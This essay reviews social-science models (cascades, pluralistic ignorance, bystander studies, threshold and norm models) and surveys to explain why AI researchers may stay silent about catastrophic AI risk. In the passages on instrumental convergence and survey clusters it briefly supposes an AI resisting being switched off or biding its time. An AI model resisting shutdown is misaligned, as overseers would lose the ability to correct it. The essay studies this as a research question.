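Disagreement of this kind weakens a cascade, because Carol learns less from a colleague's silence if she doesn't know how he reads the evidence. Differences in what people want can have a similar effect. Smith and Sørensen found that if people have different preferences, a group can reach a point where nobody learns anything decisive from past choices, and people with the same preferences keep splitting between the two options. For example, some researchers may think a 1 percent risk is worth a public warning, while others may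 think only a 30 percent risk is. Such a field could stay divided indefinitely, with no one copying anyone else.

### Evidence that nobody gathers

In the models discussed so far, everyone receives some private evidence without effort. But properly weighing the case for AI catastrophe takes days or weeks that a researcher could spend on her own work.

Bikhchandani and colleagues add a cost of investigating to the two-signal model, so each person can pay for a signal or choose without one. Ann goes first, and with no evidence she has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly. A 70 percent accurate signal raises this to 70 percent, so if being right is worth 1, she investigates when the cost is below 0.20. If her signal is reassuring, she stays silent.

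If Bob copies Ann, he has a 70 percent chance of being right. If he investigates and also gets a reassuring signal, he stays silent, as he would have done anyway. If he gets a worrying signal, it exactly cancels Ann's, and speaking is no better than silence. Neither result would make him better off than copying Ann, so he won't investigate, however little effort it takes. Carol knows this and copies Ann too, and so does everyone after Carol.

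The field's view now rests on Ann's signal alone, so it is wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when signals were free. If each researcher also has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding Ann's position, copying her is right only 68 percent of the time. Investigating would raise that to 70 percent, but researchers who don't think two percentage points are worth the trouble will copy her anyway. The field then does worse than if every member had investigated alone.

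It matters that Bob's signal is exactly as accurate as Ann's. If he could get one that is 80 percent accurate, investigating would raise his chance of being right from 70 to 80 percent, and he would pay up to 0.10 for it, compared with 0.30 if he had gone first. People have less reason to investigate when their field already seems to know more. Bikhchandani and colleagues review several models in which this eventually stops people from gathering evidence, even if signals are unbounded. In these models, a field keeps learning only if there are always more people who can investigate at almost no cost.

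A researcher's incentive to investigate AI risk depends on what she gains from getting her public position right. The severity of a possible catastrophe adds little to that incentive, because one more opinion rarely changes what happens. The people most likely to investigate are those who enjoy the subject or whose job it is.

### What 111 experts had looked into

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives some idea of how many researchers have investigated AI risk. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 of them, about 10 percent, responded. Of these, 66 percent were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and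 their agreement with nine statements. Each then read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short magazine article for comparison, and rated the statements again.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. It is central to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, because it explains how a system with a harmless goal might still resist being switched off. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent of respondents "had heard of" it, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little.

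Yet 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 percent in the detailed results). Many respondents therefore thought concern was appropriate even though they hadn't studied one of the main arguments for it. However, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

The answers formed two clusters, which the paper calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned. These correlations don't divide the field neatly into two camps, and average agreement with most statements was close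 to neutral. But the clusters are a plausible example of different starting beliefs about what evidence means. A model that does as it is told will reassure someone who thinks of AI as a tool more than someone who expects a capable agent to bide its time.

People who knew the safety ideas were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for controlling systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and knowing instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The survey's readings barely changed anyone's views, but this was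 a weak test because only 87 people reached the final part and there were four texts to compare.

Researchers can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. More than 40 percent were equally unfamiliar with two established ideas in machine learning, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields. The 21 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers have thought about the danger. It is a better measure of how many have read the safety literature, though it probably overestimates that number because people interested in AI safety were more likely to respond.

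The model of costly investigation predicts that few people will investigate, which fits these results. It also predicts that the rest won't because they think somebody else has, but the survey didn't measure people's reasons. Respondents who hadn't investigated may have been busy or thought the question silly. The survey also took place after the public statements of 2023, so these respondents could have picked up their concern from famous colleagues.

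### Which parts of the cascade survive

In nearly every version of the model, a researcher deciding whether to speak or investigate has little reason to consider the benefit to colleagues who would learn from her choice. This inefficiency slows the field's learning when private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, and can stop it altogether when investigation takes effort. Fewer versions predict that mistaken silence is permanent, because strong evidence, finely graded statements or a full exchange of reasons can each end it.

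In the original cascade model, most researchers have evidence they never use, and a confidential survey could collect it. If investigating takes effort and only Ann has done it, a survey would find no unused evidence, and the field would learn more from paying ten people to study the question independently. If a published result as reliable as Ann's signal brought the odds back to even, the next researcher would have the same reason to investigate as Ann did. We should therefore expect people to respond to such news by investigating first, with any warnings coming later.

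If everyone had copied Ann, every researcher would also give the same confidential estimate, a 30 percent chance of serious risk. In the original cascade, researchers with worrying signals would say 43 percent and those with reassuring ones about 12 percent. Answers to AI Impacts' latest survey were spread far more widely. Some of that spread must come from people guessing on the spot. The rest must come from researchers having evidence of very different strengths or interpreting it differently, which the two-signal model doesn't allow.

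## Pluralistic ignorance as a rival explanation

In a cascade, a worried researcher becomes less worried because her colleagues are quiet. Under pluralistic ignorance, she and many others stay as worried as their own evidence makes them, but each wrongly believes that most of their colleagues aren't worried.

The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea in 1924, and the term first appeared in a 1931 book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research since then, describes Katz's survey of college students. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them. Those who favoured admission were in the majority but thought they were in the minority. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied a milder case, in which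 students believe they are less comfortable with drinking on campus than their fellow students are.

Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared error. Suppose 60 percent of a field is worried about AI, but the worried members guess the figure is 40 percent and the rest guess 20. The worried members guess higher because people tend to assume that others resemble them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Both groups still guess too low, which makes this a case of pluralistic ignorance.

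In the original cascade model, researchers are right about what their colleagues believe, though they may be wrong about AI. Once Ann and Bob have stayed silent, every researcher thinks a serious risk is less likely than not and knows that the others think so too.

Pluralistic ignorance also doesn't require people to choose in sequence. Thousands of researchers who have never seen anyone make a decision about AI risk can all assume that their colleagues aren't worried. Pluralistic ignorance therefore avoids most of the problems that cascade models face when people choose when to act and can't see each other's choices.

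Silence caused by a cascade should also end differently from silence caused by pluralistic ignorance. A worrying technical result can break a cascade, but it doesn't correct researchers' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think. A researcher who thinks she is alone in her worry may read the result, worry more, and still think she is alone. A survey showing that her colleagues are also worried could correct her mistake, even if it contained no new evidence about AI.

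### How a field can misjudge itself

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that pluralistic ignorance arose in groups whose members could see little of one another. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland later pointed out that it also arises in small groups whose members watch one another closely. AI researchers are in both situations because they belong to a field of thousands and work in laboratories of perhaps ten.

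In a large group, people judge opinion from the members they notice, who may not be typical. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, prison guards and inmates each overestimated how hostile their own side was to the other, because hardliners tended to act as spokesmen. Students at Vassar, a liberal college, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, because the most liberal ones were the most visible. People around the world underestimate how much others care about climate change, partly because the media give so much space to people who deny it.

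Pluralistic ignorance would produce silence about AI risk if the researchers who talked most about catastrophe were dismissing it. But since 2023, some of the most conspicuous researchers have been warning of extinction, so people in the field could now be overestimating their colleagues' concern.

People can also be slow to notice that others in their group have privately changed their minds. Many white Americans went along with segregation after they had stopped supporting it, because they thought other white Americans still supported it. The median probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, so they had less opportunity to make this mistake before 2023.

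In small groups, people misjudge what others think because they can see how others behave. Miller and McFarland give the example of a lecture that nobody understands. When the lecturer asks for questions, each student stays quiet for fear of looking stupid but assumes that the others are quiet because they understand. A student who couldn't see the others would probably have assumed that they found the lecture hard too.

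### Is the mistake reasonable?

The philosophers Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen proposed a formal definition in 2014. It applies to a group whose members

- all believe something,
- all believe that everyone else believes the opposite,
- all act as if they believed the opposite, and
- all treat the others' actions as strong evidence of what the others believe.

They argued that the second belief is often rational. A student at a party sees everyone else drinking heavily. His only evidence that they might not enjoy it is that he doesn't, and their behavior is stronger evidence that they do.

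*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* disputes that pluralistic ignorance can be rational. Its main example is a dictator who punishes dissent and asks thirty advisers about a new policy. One adviser thinks the policy is bad but praises it, and the other twenty-nine praise it too. She can't reasonably conclude that they like it, because they would have praised it whatever they thought. The paper also adds to the definition of pluralistic ignorance the condition that people hide their views because they expect to suffer socially for showing them.

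The same reasoning applies to Carol, who is worried about AI but hasn't said so publicly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob is worried too, and knows that only one worried researcher in twenty speaks up. Bob's silence should then lower her estimate to 49 percent. For it to fall to 10 percent, she would have to believe that about nine in ten worried researchers speak up, even though she hasn't.

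So pluralistic ignorance about AI risk requires researchers to overlook something they could work out from their own behaviour, or to base their view of the field on a few unrepresentative people. People do overlook such things, as the students in London did when they saw that nobody had invested and failed to allow for how hesitant the others were.

A researcher who reasons well would be unsure what her colleagues think, and might stay quiet for that reason. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* does not count this as pluralistic ignorance, which requires a definite belief that others disagree. But such uncertainty is easier to imagine among scientists than that belief, and it could produce just as much silence.

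### A cascade about opinions

Cristina Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui connected pluralistic ignorance with information cascades in 1999 to explain how norms that most people dislike can survive. The connection is easiest to see if we keep the original cascade model but change what people are trying to find out.

Suppose each researcher wants her public position to match what most of her colleagues privately think. Either 70 percent of the field is worried or 30 percent is, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Each researcher's own view is evidence of which is true, so a worried researcher starts out 70 percent sure that most of the field is worried.

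The arithmetic is the same as before. If Ann and Bob are both silent, Carol puts the chance that most of her colleagues are worried at 43 percent, so she stays silent even if she is worried. A field in which 70 percent are worried has a 25 percent chance of settling into silence. But here Carol's estimate of the danger has not changed. A confidential survey would find that 70 percent of the field was worried, while respondents guessed on average that 44 percent was.

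This version explains how rational people could misjudge one another, but it brings back the cascade model's assumptions of a fixed order and visible refusals. It is also very fragile, because publishing the survey would end the silence immediately.

### The smoke-filled room

The experiment most often cited in this debate is in Latane and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Participants filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent.

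| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One participant with two actors who ignored it | 10% reported it |
| Three real participants | Somebody reported it in 38% of groups (three of eight) |

If three people each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in 98 percent of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in only 38 percent of groups, although the smoke eventually made some groups cough. One of the 24 people in these groups reported it in the first four minutes. We would expect a rate of 38 percent if each person had about a 15 percent chance of reporting. Real participants therefore held one another back almost as much as the actors did, although eight groups are too few to measure this precisely.

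The result with the actors is less surprising. Grace compares it to a person surrounded by people who say they have thought about advanced AI and concluded that it is fine. Such a person might reasonably be reassured, as in a cascade. The result with the groups of real participants is more troubling, because their only reason to be calm was that the others seemed calm.

Psychologists usually explain the result by pluralistic ignorance, in which uneasy people all try to look calm and so see only calm faces. But the participants who hadn't reported the smoke all said afterwards that they had rejected the idea of a fire. They took the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suspected a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the others.

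If they were telling the truth, their private views no longer differed from their behaviour. They may have begun in pluralistic ignorance, but they ended up more like people in a cascade. If something similar happened to AI researchers, a confidential survey would find little hidden worry, because the researchers would have persuaded themselves not to worry.

People also took longer to notice the smoke when they were with others. Half of those who were alone noticed it within five seconds, but in groups the median time until the first person noticed was 20 seconds. Latane and Darley thought people in groups keep their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare. Similarly, a researcher whose colleagues seem calm about AI risk may never look into it, and so have no worry to hide.

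An earlier experiment is harder to explain by people's calm appearance. As a Macmillan psychology textbook describes it, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The participants couldn't see one another, so they didn't have to look calm and couldn't be reassured by how calm the others looked.

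FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching page on this research, describes another of Latané and Darley's explanations, diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because someone else may. In the case of AI, a researcher would stay quiet because she thinks her colleagues are worried and expects one of them to speak, whereas under pluralistic ignorance she would stay quiet because she thinks they aren't worried.

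Suppose a public warning is worth ten times as much to each worried researcher as the trouble of giving it, and that one warning is enough. If all of them behave alike, each speaks with the probability that makes speaking and staying quiet equally attractive. The chance that nobody speaks is then 1 percent when two researchers are worried and close to 10 percent when thousands are. On average, only two or three speak, however many are worried. This resembles a field with a few prominent voices and thousands of quiet members, but the model doesn't explain why the others stay quiet once the first warnings have failed to settle the matter.

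### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017, Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why people did so little about advanced AI. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people find it easier to leave the building when they hear an alarm. He concluded that people can then leave without fear of looking foolish because the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows there is a reason to leave, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

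He thought that AI would never provide such a moment, because people could always dispute what any advance showed. He also thought that people misread their own hesitation, mistaking worry about what others think for doubt about whether there is a fire. If he is right, worried researchers might report low estimates of the risk even in confidence, because they don't recognise their own reluctance. That would make his account hard to test with surveys.

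His evidence from AI itself was anecdotal. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had largely agreed that human-level AI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. The panelists seem to have expressed more confidence in public than they could support, which resembles the classroom where every student thinks the others have understood. But particular achievements are hard to forecast, and someone can reasonably doubt that human-level AI is near without having a list of things AI won't do in two years.

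### Grace's objections

Grace doubted that alarms work the way Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though a smoke alarm was also sounding. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then moved quickly when someone in a fire warden's vest told them to leave.

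She suggests that alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give people a reason to leave other than their own fear. In schools and dormitories, people also leave because they'd get into trouble if they stayed. Most of these effects come in degrees, so AI researchers might not need one decisive event. For example, a researcher can cite a survey of her colleagues instead of saying that she is frightened, and a laboratory can write its safety rules years before anyone needs them.

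Her historical argument is that people have acted on several risks without a single alarm:

- **The ozone layer.** In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying ozone, and bans followed. Smaller groups of scientists had already been worried enough to investigate.
- **Recombinant DNA.** A few scientists became concerned about experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Their concern led to a conference at Asilomar, although other scientists opposed them to the end.
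- **Climate change.** Concern grew over a long period, and people disagree about which event, if any, was the alarm.

These cases show that a group can escape the paralysis, but not that it usually does so in time. Grace chose risks that people eventually took seriously, and a list of risks they ignored until it was too late might be just as long. The ozone report could also count as an alarm, since an official body told everyone at once that the danger was probably real. The cases are better evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that silence lasts until the end than against pluralistic ignorance, which can end gradually as people learn what others think.

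Grace also questioned whether the smoke experiment shows that people hide their fear. A group that reacts less than an individual isn't necessarily making a mistake. Three people who all doubt the smoke is dangerous have more evidence than one, and people on their own may overreact. The danger in these experiments is always fake, so they can't easily show whose reaction would be right in a real emergency. This objection is weaker for the groups made up entirely of real participants. People tested alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, so the members of these groups were probably not all judging it harmless independently.

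She also suggests that people dislike standing out, whether or not fear is involved. She lists things that feel similarly hard to do in front of others, such as wearing a cape, dancing before anybody else does, or leaving a room because banknotes are falling past the window. She thinks somebody who walks out may seem to be asking the others to follow, which is embarrassing if they don't.

Grace proposes a way to tell whether people in the smoky room mainly fear looking frightened or mainly fear seeming to lead the group. She imagines someone saying on the way out, "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." Saying this should make leaving harder for people who mainly fear looking frightened, and easier for people who mainly fear seeming to lead. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier. If the same is true of AI researchers, they should find it easier to state a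 personal worry than to sign a letter telling the whole field what to do.

She also points out that people are often eager to share their fears once there is a group that will approve of them. Embarrassment may therefore matter most for the first few people who speak, because later speakers can join a camp and mind much less if the other camp laughs at them.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

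None of this evidence measures what AI researchers believe about one another. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) measured this among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, they asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, then asked them to predict what share of the field would agree.

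The analysis used answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, roughly 5 percent of the about 6,300 people who met this condition.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
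| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Automation could plausibly cause social change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
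| Built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 37% | 51% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |

The average guess was within two percentage points of the truth on the first and third statements, the two closest to AI risk. Respondents on average correctly guessed that only a minority of researchers thought a catastrophe plausible and that a majority thought AGI should be a priority. If pluralistic ignorance were keeping the field quiet, we would expect guesses well below the actual figures.

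The votes in Katz's study were puzzling because the fraternity members who hid their view were the majority. People who know they are in the minority may stay silent simply because they expect disapproval, without misjudging their colleagues' views. The survey result therefore makes penalties for speaking a more plausible explanation than pluralistic ignorance, at least for these researchers.

The same survey found large errors on other subjects, so the method could detect them. Respondents thought that nearly half the field believed scaling would solve almost everything, but only 17 percent did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of larger models gave a misleading picture of the field, much as Vassar's most liberal students gave a misleading picture of their college.

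The result on dubious research is the most relevant to expert silence. Two thirds of respondents were privately critical of their own field's work, but on average they guessed that just under half were. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics might be less willing to speak in public, or that people see them as less representative than they are. Researchers may therefore have been in pluralistic ignorance about the quality of their science while judging opinion on AGI correctly. One reason for the difference could be that people had argued openly about AGI for years.

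### How much the match proves

Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20 to 80–100 percent, and the averages treat each choice as the middle of its range. If every respondent had known the true figures, they would all have chosen 20–40 percent for catastrophe and 40–60 percent for the priority of AGI, giving averages of 30 and 50. The actual averages were 37 and 56, so respondents may have slightly overestimated their colleagues' concern.

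A more serious problem is that people who don't know tend to guess near the middle. This alone could explain the average guess of 56 percent for AGI, since true agreement was also near the middle. It could also explain much of the apparent error on scaling, social change and dubious research, where the guesses were all close to 50 percent but true agreement was not. The result on built-in assumptions is better evidence of a shared mistake. About half the field agreed with that statement, so guessing near the middle would have produced an accurate average, but the average guess was 37 percent.

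The result on catastrophe withstands this problem fairly well. If half the respondents had no idea and chose the middle range, the other half must have averaged 24 percent to produce the overall average of 37. That is only six points below what perfectly informed people would have scored. On the priority of AGI, the other half would have averaged 62, above the true figure. Middling guesses could therefore hide a small underestimate of concern about catastrophe, but not a belief that almost nobody is concerned.

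Averages can still hide large errors that cancel out. On whether governments should regulate NLP systems, respondents guessed on average that 35 percent would agree, and 41 percent did, but 31 percent of respondents guessed that fewer than 20 percent would. If guesses about catastrophe were as widely spread, some worried researchers may have thought that almost no one shared their view. However, people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them (the false consensus effect), which makes it more likely that the lowest guesses came from researchers who weren't worried.

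The sample also limits the survey's findings. Thirty-seven percent of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter, and more than three quarters used Twitter to follow the field. Researchers who don't see the debate there may have judged their colleagues' views less accurately. The United States was also overrepresented, accounting for 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of members of the field's main association. Respondents were guessing the views of all 6,300 authors, while the "actual" figures come only from those who answered. If the people who didn't answer were less worried, the respondents overestimated concern.

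The survey's statements also don't exactly measure the concern that experts may be keeping quiet about. Somebody who thinks AGI should be a priority may be excited about it rather than worried. Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder version, so the 36 percent may understate concern. The survey also covered only one part of AI, six months before ChatGPT's release. Since then, researchers have seen famous colleagues warn of extinction, which may have changed what they think the rest of the field believes.

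Even perfectly accurate guesses wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because common knowledge requires more than knowing what others think. Carol might know that a third of the field is worried but think Bob doesn't know, and so expect him to laugh at her. Michael and colleagues point out that publishing their results lets researchers "know that we know" that AGI is controversial. Their survey was a small step towards the common knowledge Yudkowsky thought was missing.

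The survey also asked about the whole field, while a researcher may care more about the people she works with. If 36 percent of researchers are worried and they are spread evenly, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of a worried researcher's nine colleagues is worried too. She could know the figure for the field and still think she is the only worried person in her laboratory if nobody there discusses it. To test for that, researchers would have to guess the views of their laboratory colleagues, and then everyone in the laboratory would have to give their own views in confidence.

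## Norms, penalties and reputation as a rival explanation

A researcher may know exactly what her colleagues think about AI risk and still keep quiet because speaking would harm her in some way. The cascade model rules this out by assuming that people care only about being right. Accounts based on norms and penalties include the harm from speaking. In most of them, Carol's estimate of the danger stays at the 70 percent that her own evidence supports.

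Even a small penalty for disagreeing changes the cascade model's results. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues add a benefit from agreeing with people who chose earlier. Suppose that being right is worth 1, and that each silent colleague adds 0.01 to the value of silence and takes 0.01 from the value of speaking. Bob's worrying signal exactly offsets Ann's silence, so in the original model he tosses a coin. With the added benefit, he copies Ann, and so does everyone after him. A field facing a serious risk then falls silent 30 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

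The silence also becomes harder to break as more colleagues stay silent, whereas their number made no difference in the original model. A researcher with n silent colleagues, and none who have spoken, speaks only if she thinks the chance of serious risk is above 0.5 + 0.01n. After ten silences she has to be more than 60 percent sure, after thirty more than 80 percent, and after fifty no evidence is enough. If somebody then publishes a worrying result as reliable as one private signal, a researcher who also has a worrying signal of her own would be 70 percent sure, so she would speak after ten silences but not after thirty.

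### When is silence a norm?

Cristina Bicchieri gave an exact definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and
- they believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

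Most AI researchers say nothing about catastrophe, but this shows only that the first condition could easily be met. If they are all busy with other things, their silence is a shared habit, and a researcher who broke it would lose nothing. Calling the silence a norm requires evidence that researchers expect disapproval for breaking it.

The norm might also be a general one, unrelated to AI risk. Many scientists think that researchers should speak in public only about subjects they have studied. That rule would silence most of the survey respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, and many of those respondents would probably approve of it.

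In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for cases where social pressure leads people to publicly express views that differ from their private ones. A worried researcher who tells a journalist that fears about AI are overblown is falsifying her view. Merely avoiding the subject is milder and easier to live with.

Kuran also argued that the damage from social pressure can continue after the pressure ends. People who hide an opinion also hide the facts and arguments behind it, so newcomers never hear them and may sincerely believe what their elders only pretended to believe. Penalties in the 2000s could therefore help explain why someone who entered the field in 2015 never thought about catastrophe. A survey would classify that person as inattentive, so this version of the account is very hard to test.

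The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process, the "spiral of silence", in the 1970s. People sense which opinions are gaining ground and fear isolation if they hold an unpopular one. Those who feel outnumbered speak less, which makes their view look rarer than it is, so others who share it fall silent too. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence* includes a "hardcore" group among the theory's components and notes that researchers dispute whether fear of isolation is the cause.

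The evidence for the spiral is mixed. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies and found that people who think others agree with them are more willing to say what they think. But the average correlation was only about 0.1, so perceived support accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in willingness to speak. Testing a spiral requires following the same people over time, which few studies have done. Matthes did so in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, using three rounds of a survey about unemployment, and reported that changes in the perceived climate of opinion went with changes in what people were willing to say.

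These studies are about political opinions, and most people's jobs don't depend on what they say about unemployment. The pressure could be stronger on a researcher whose grants and promotion depend on her colleagues. The spiral of silence also doesn't require her to misjudge her colleagues' views, so the accurate guesses that language researchers made about their colleagues in 2022 don't count against it.

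### Ten researchers and their thresholds

Suppose ten researchers are all worried about AI, but differ in how many others must say so before they will. The first will speak even if nobody else has. The second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

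If the second researcher waits for two people to speak instead of one, the first still speaks, but the other nine stay silent because none of them is willing to be second.

The example adapts one about a riot in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The table shows the effects of other small changes.

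| Thresholds | Average threshold | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 … 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| The same, but the 1 becomes a 2 | 4.6 | 1 |
| The same, but the 5 becomes a 6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| The same, but the 0 becomes a 1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Everyone's threshold is 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last group is by far the most willing to speak, yet nobody in it does. Each person's belief about AI is the same in every row, and in the middle three rows one person has become slightly more cautious. Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. He thought newspapers would describe one of his two crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as a troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens, although the crowds differ by one member.

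Thresholds can differ because people's positions differ. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would. A doctoral student and a retired professor who are equally worried about AI might also have very different thresholds. But somebody might wait for two colleagues to speak because she would learn something from their decision, and from the outside she would look the same as somebody afraid of being laughed at.

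The arithmetic also assumes that people stick rigidly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this assumption in computer simulations of groups whose thresholds centred on a quarter of the group. When everyone in a group of 100 obeyed their threshold exactly, only about a quarter of the runs ended with nearly everyone taking part. When people departed from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time, every run ended with everyone taking part, within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed about ten rounds. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before, because they had too few chances for someone to depart from their threshold.

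An accident as small as an unguarded remark in an interview could break the silence. If worried researchers' thresholds were this low and they could all see one another, a silence resting on thresholds alone would be unlikely to last in a field of thousands, though it could last for years in a laboratory of ten. Thresholds well above a quarter would make silence more durable in the larger field too, but nobody has measured them.

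### Enforcing a rule one dislikes

Fear of disapproval makes sense only if someone would disapprove. If nearly all experts are privately worried about AI risk, it is not obvious who would punish a colleague for saying so.

In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) argue that people who follow a rule only to fit in worry that others will doubt their sincerity, so they try to prove it by criticising those who break the rule. They call this false enforcement. In their academic example, everyone praises a scholar whose work few understand, and someone who privately finds it incomprehensible can avoid suspicion by disparaging colleagues who fail to appreciate it. Each person who does this gives the others more reason to do the same.

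In their simulation, 1,000 people each have eight neighbours. A few truly believe in a rule, and everyone else privately opposes it with a firmness S that varies between 0 and 0.38. An opponent follows the rule if the share of her neighbours pressing for it, minus the share pressing against it, is greater than S. The threshold for pressing her neighbours to follow it too is higher, at S + 0.125, because enforcing a rule takes more effort than obeying it.

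If three true believers live side by side and see people breaking the rule all around them, they start to complain. A neighbour next to all three then has three of her eight neighbours pressing her, a share of 0.375. That exceeds S + 0.125 for anyone whose S is below 0.25, about two thirds of the opponents. Those who give in start to press their own neighbours, and the pressure spreads outwards. Eventually almost everyone obeys and enforces a rule that almost everyone dislikes, and the believers can stop complaining.

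The result depends on who can see whom. Five believers scattered at random among 995 opponents had no effect, and neither did a very small minority in a population where everyone watched everyone else. Five believers clustered together could set off the whole process, even when an equal number of equally stubborn opponents were added. Links between distant neighbourhoods, which usually help ideas spread, made the process less likely.

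Pluralistic ignorance without enforcement is fragile, because one person who speaks up and suffers no harm shows the others that they were mistaken. With false enforcement, people scold the speaker for a view they privately share, and onlookers learn that their fear was justified. False enforcement therefore fits a persistent silence better than the cascade model does, since in a cascade a little public news can be enough to end the silence.

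It fits AI research less well in other respects. Researchers meet at the same few conferences and read the same social media, so the field has many of the long-distance links that hinder the process. Much of the silence also comes from people who aren't worried, so they would not be enforcing anything against their own beliefs. The prominent scientists who publicly dismiss the risk, such as Yann LeCun, seem to mean it. Centola and colleagues concede that it may be nearly impossible to find convincing evidence that a rule's supporters are impostors.

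### Protecting one's name as a good judge

A researcher can also fear being wrong in public, even if nobody minds what she thinks. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows how this fear can lead to reputational herding, in which a manager who cares about her reputation in the job market copies other managers' investments and ignores what she knows herself.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), set out that paper's model and compared it with information cascades. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either a good or a poor judge of investments, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Observers later see how the investment turned out and revise their opinion of each manager.

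Suppose half of AI researchers are good judges whose evidence is right 90 percent of the time, and the other half do no better than a coin toss. A researcher's evidence is then right 70 percent of the time on average, as before. If her position turns out to be right, the chance that she is a good judge rises from 50 to 64 percent. If it turns out to be wrong, the chance falls to 17 percent. A researcher who wants to be thought a good judge therefore takes whichever position is more likely to be right, so Carol still follows Ann and Bob. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the reputation and cascade models lead to the same choices when signals are independent and take only two values, provided that the gain from a good investment equals the loss from a bad one.

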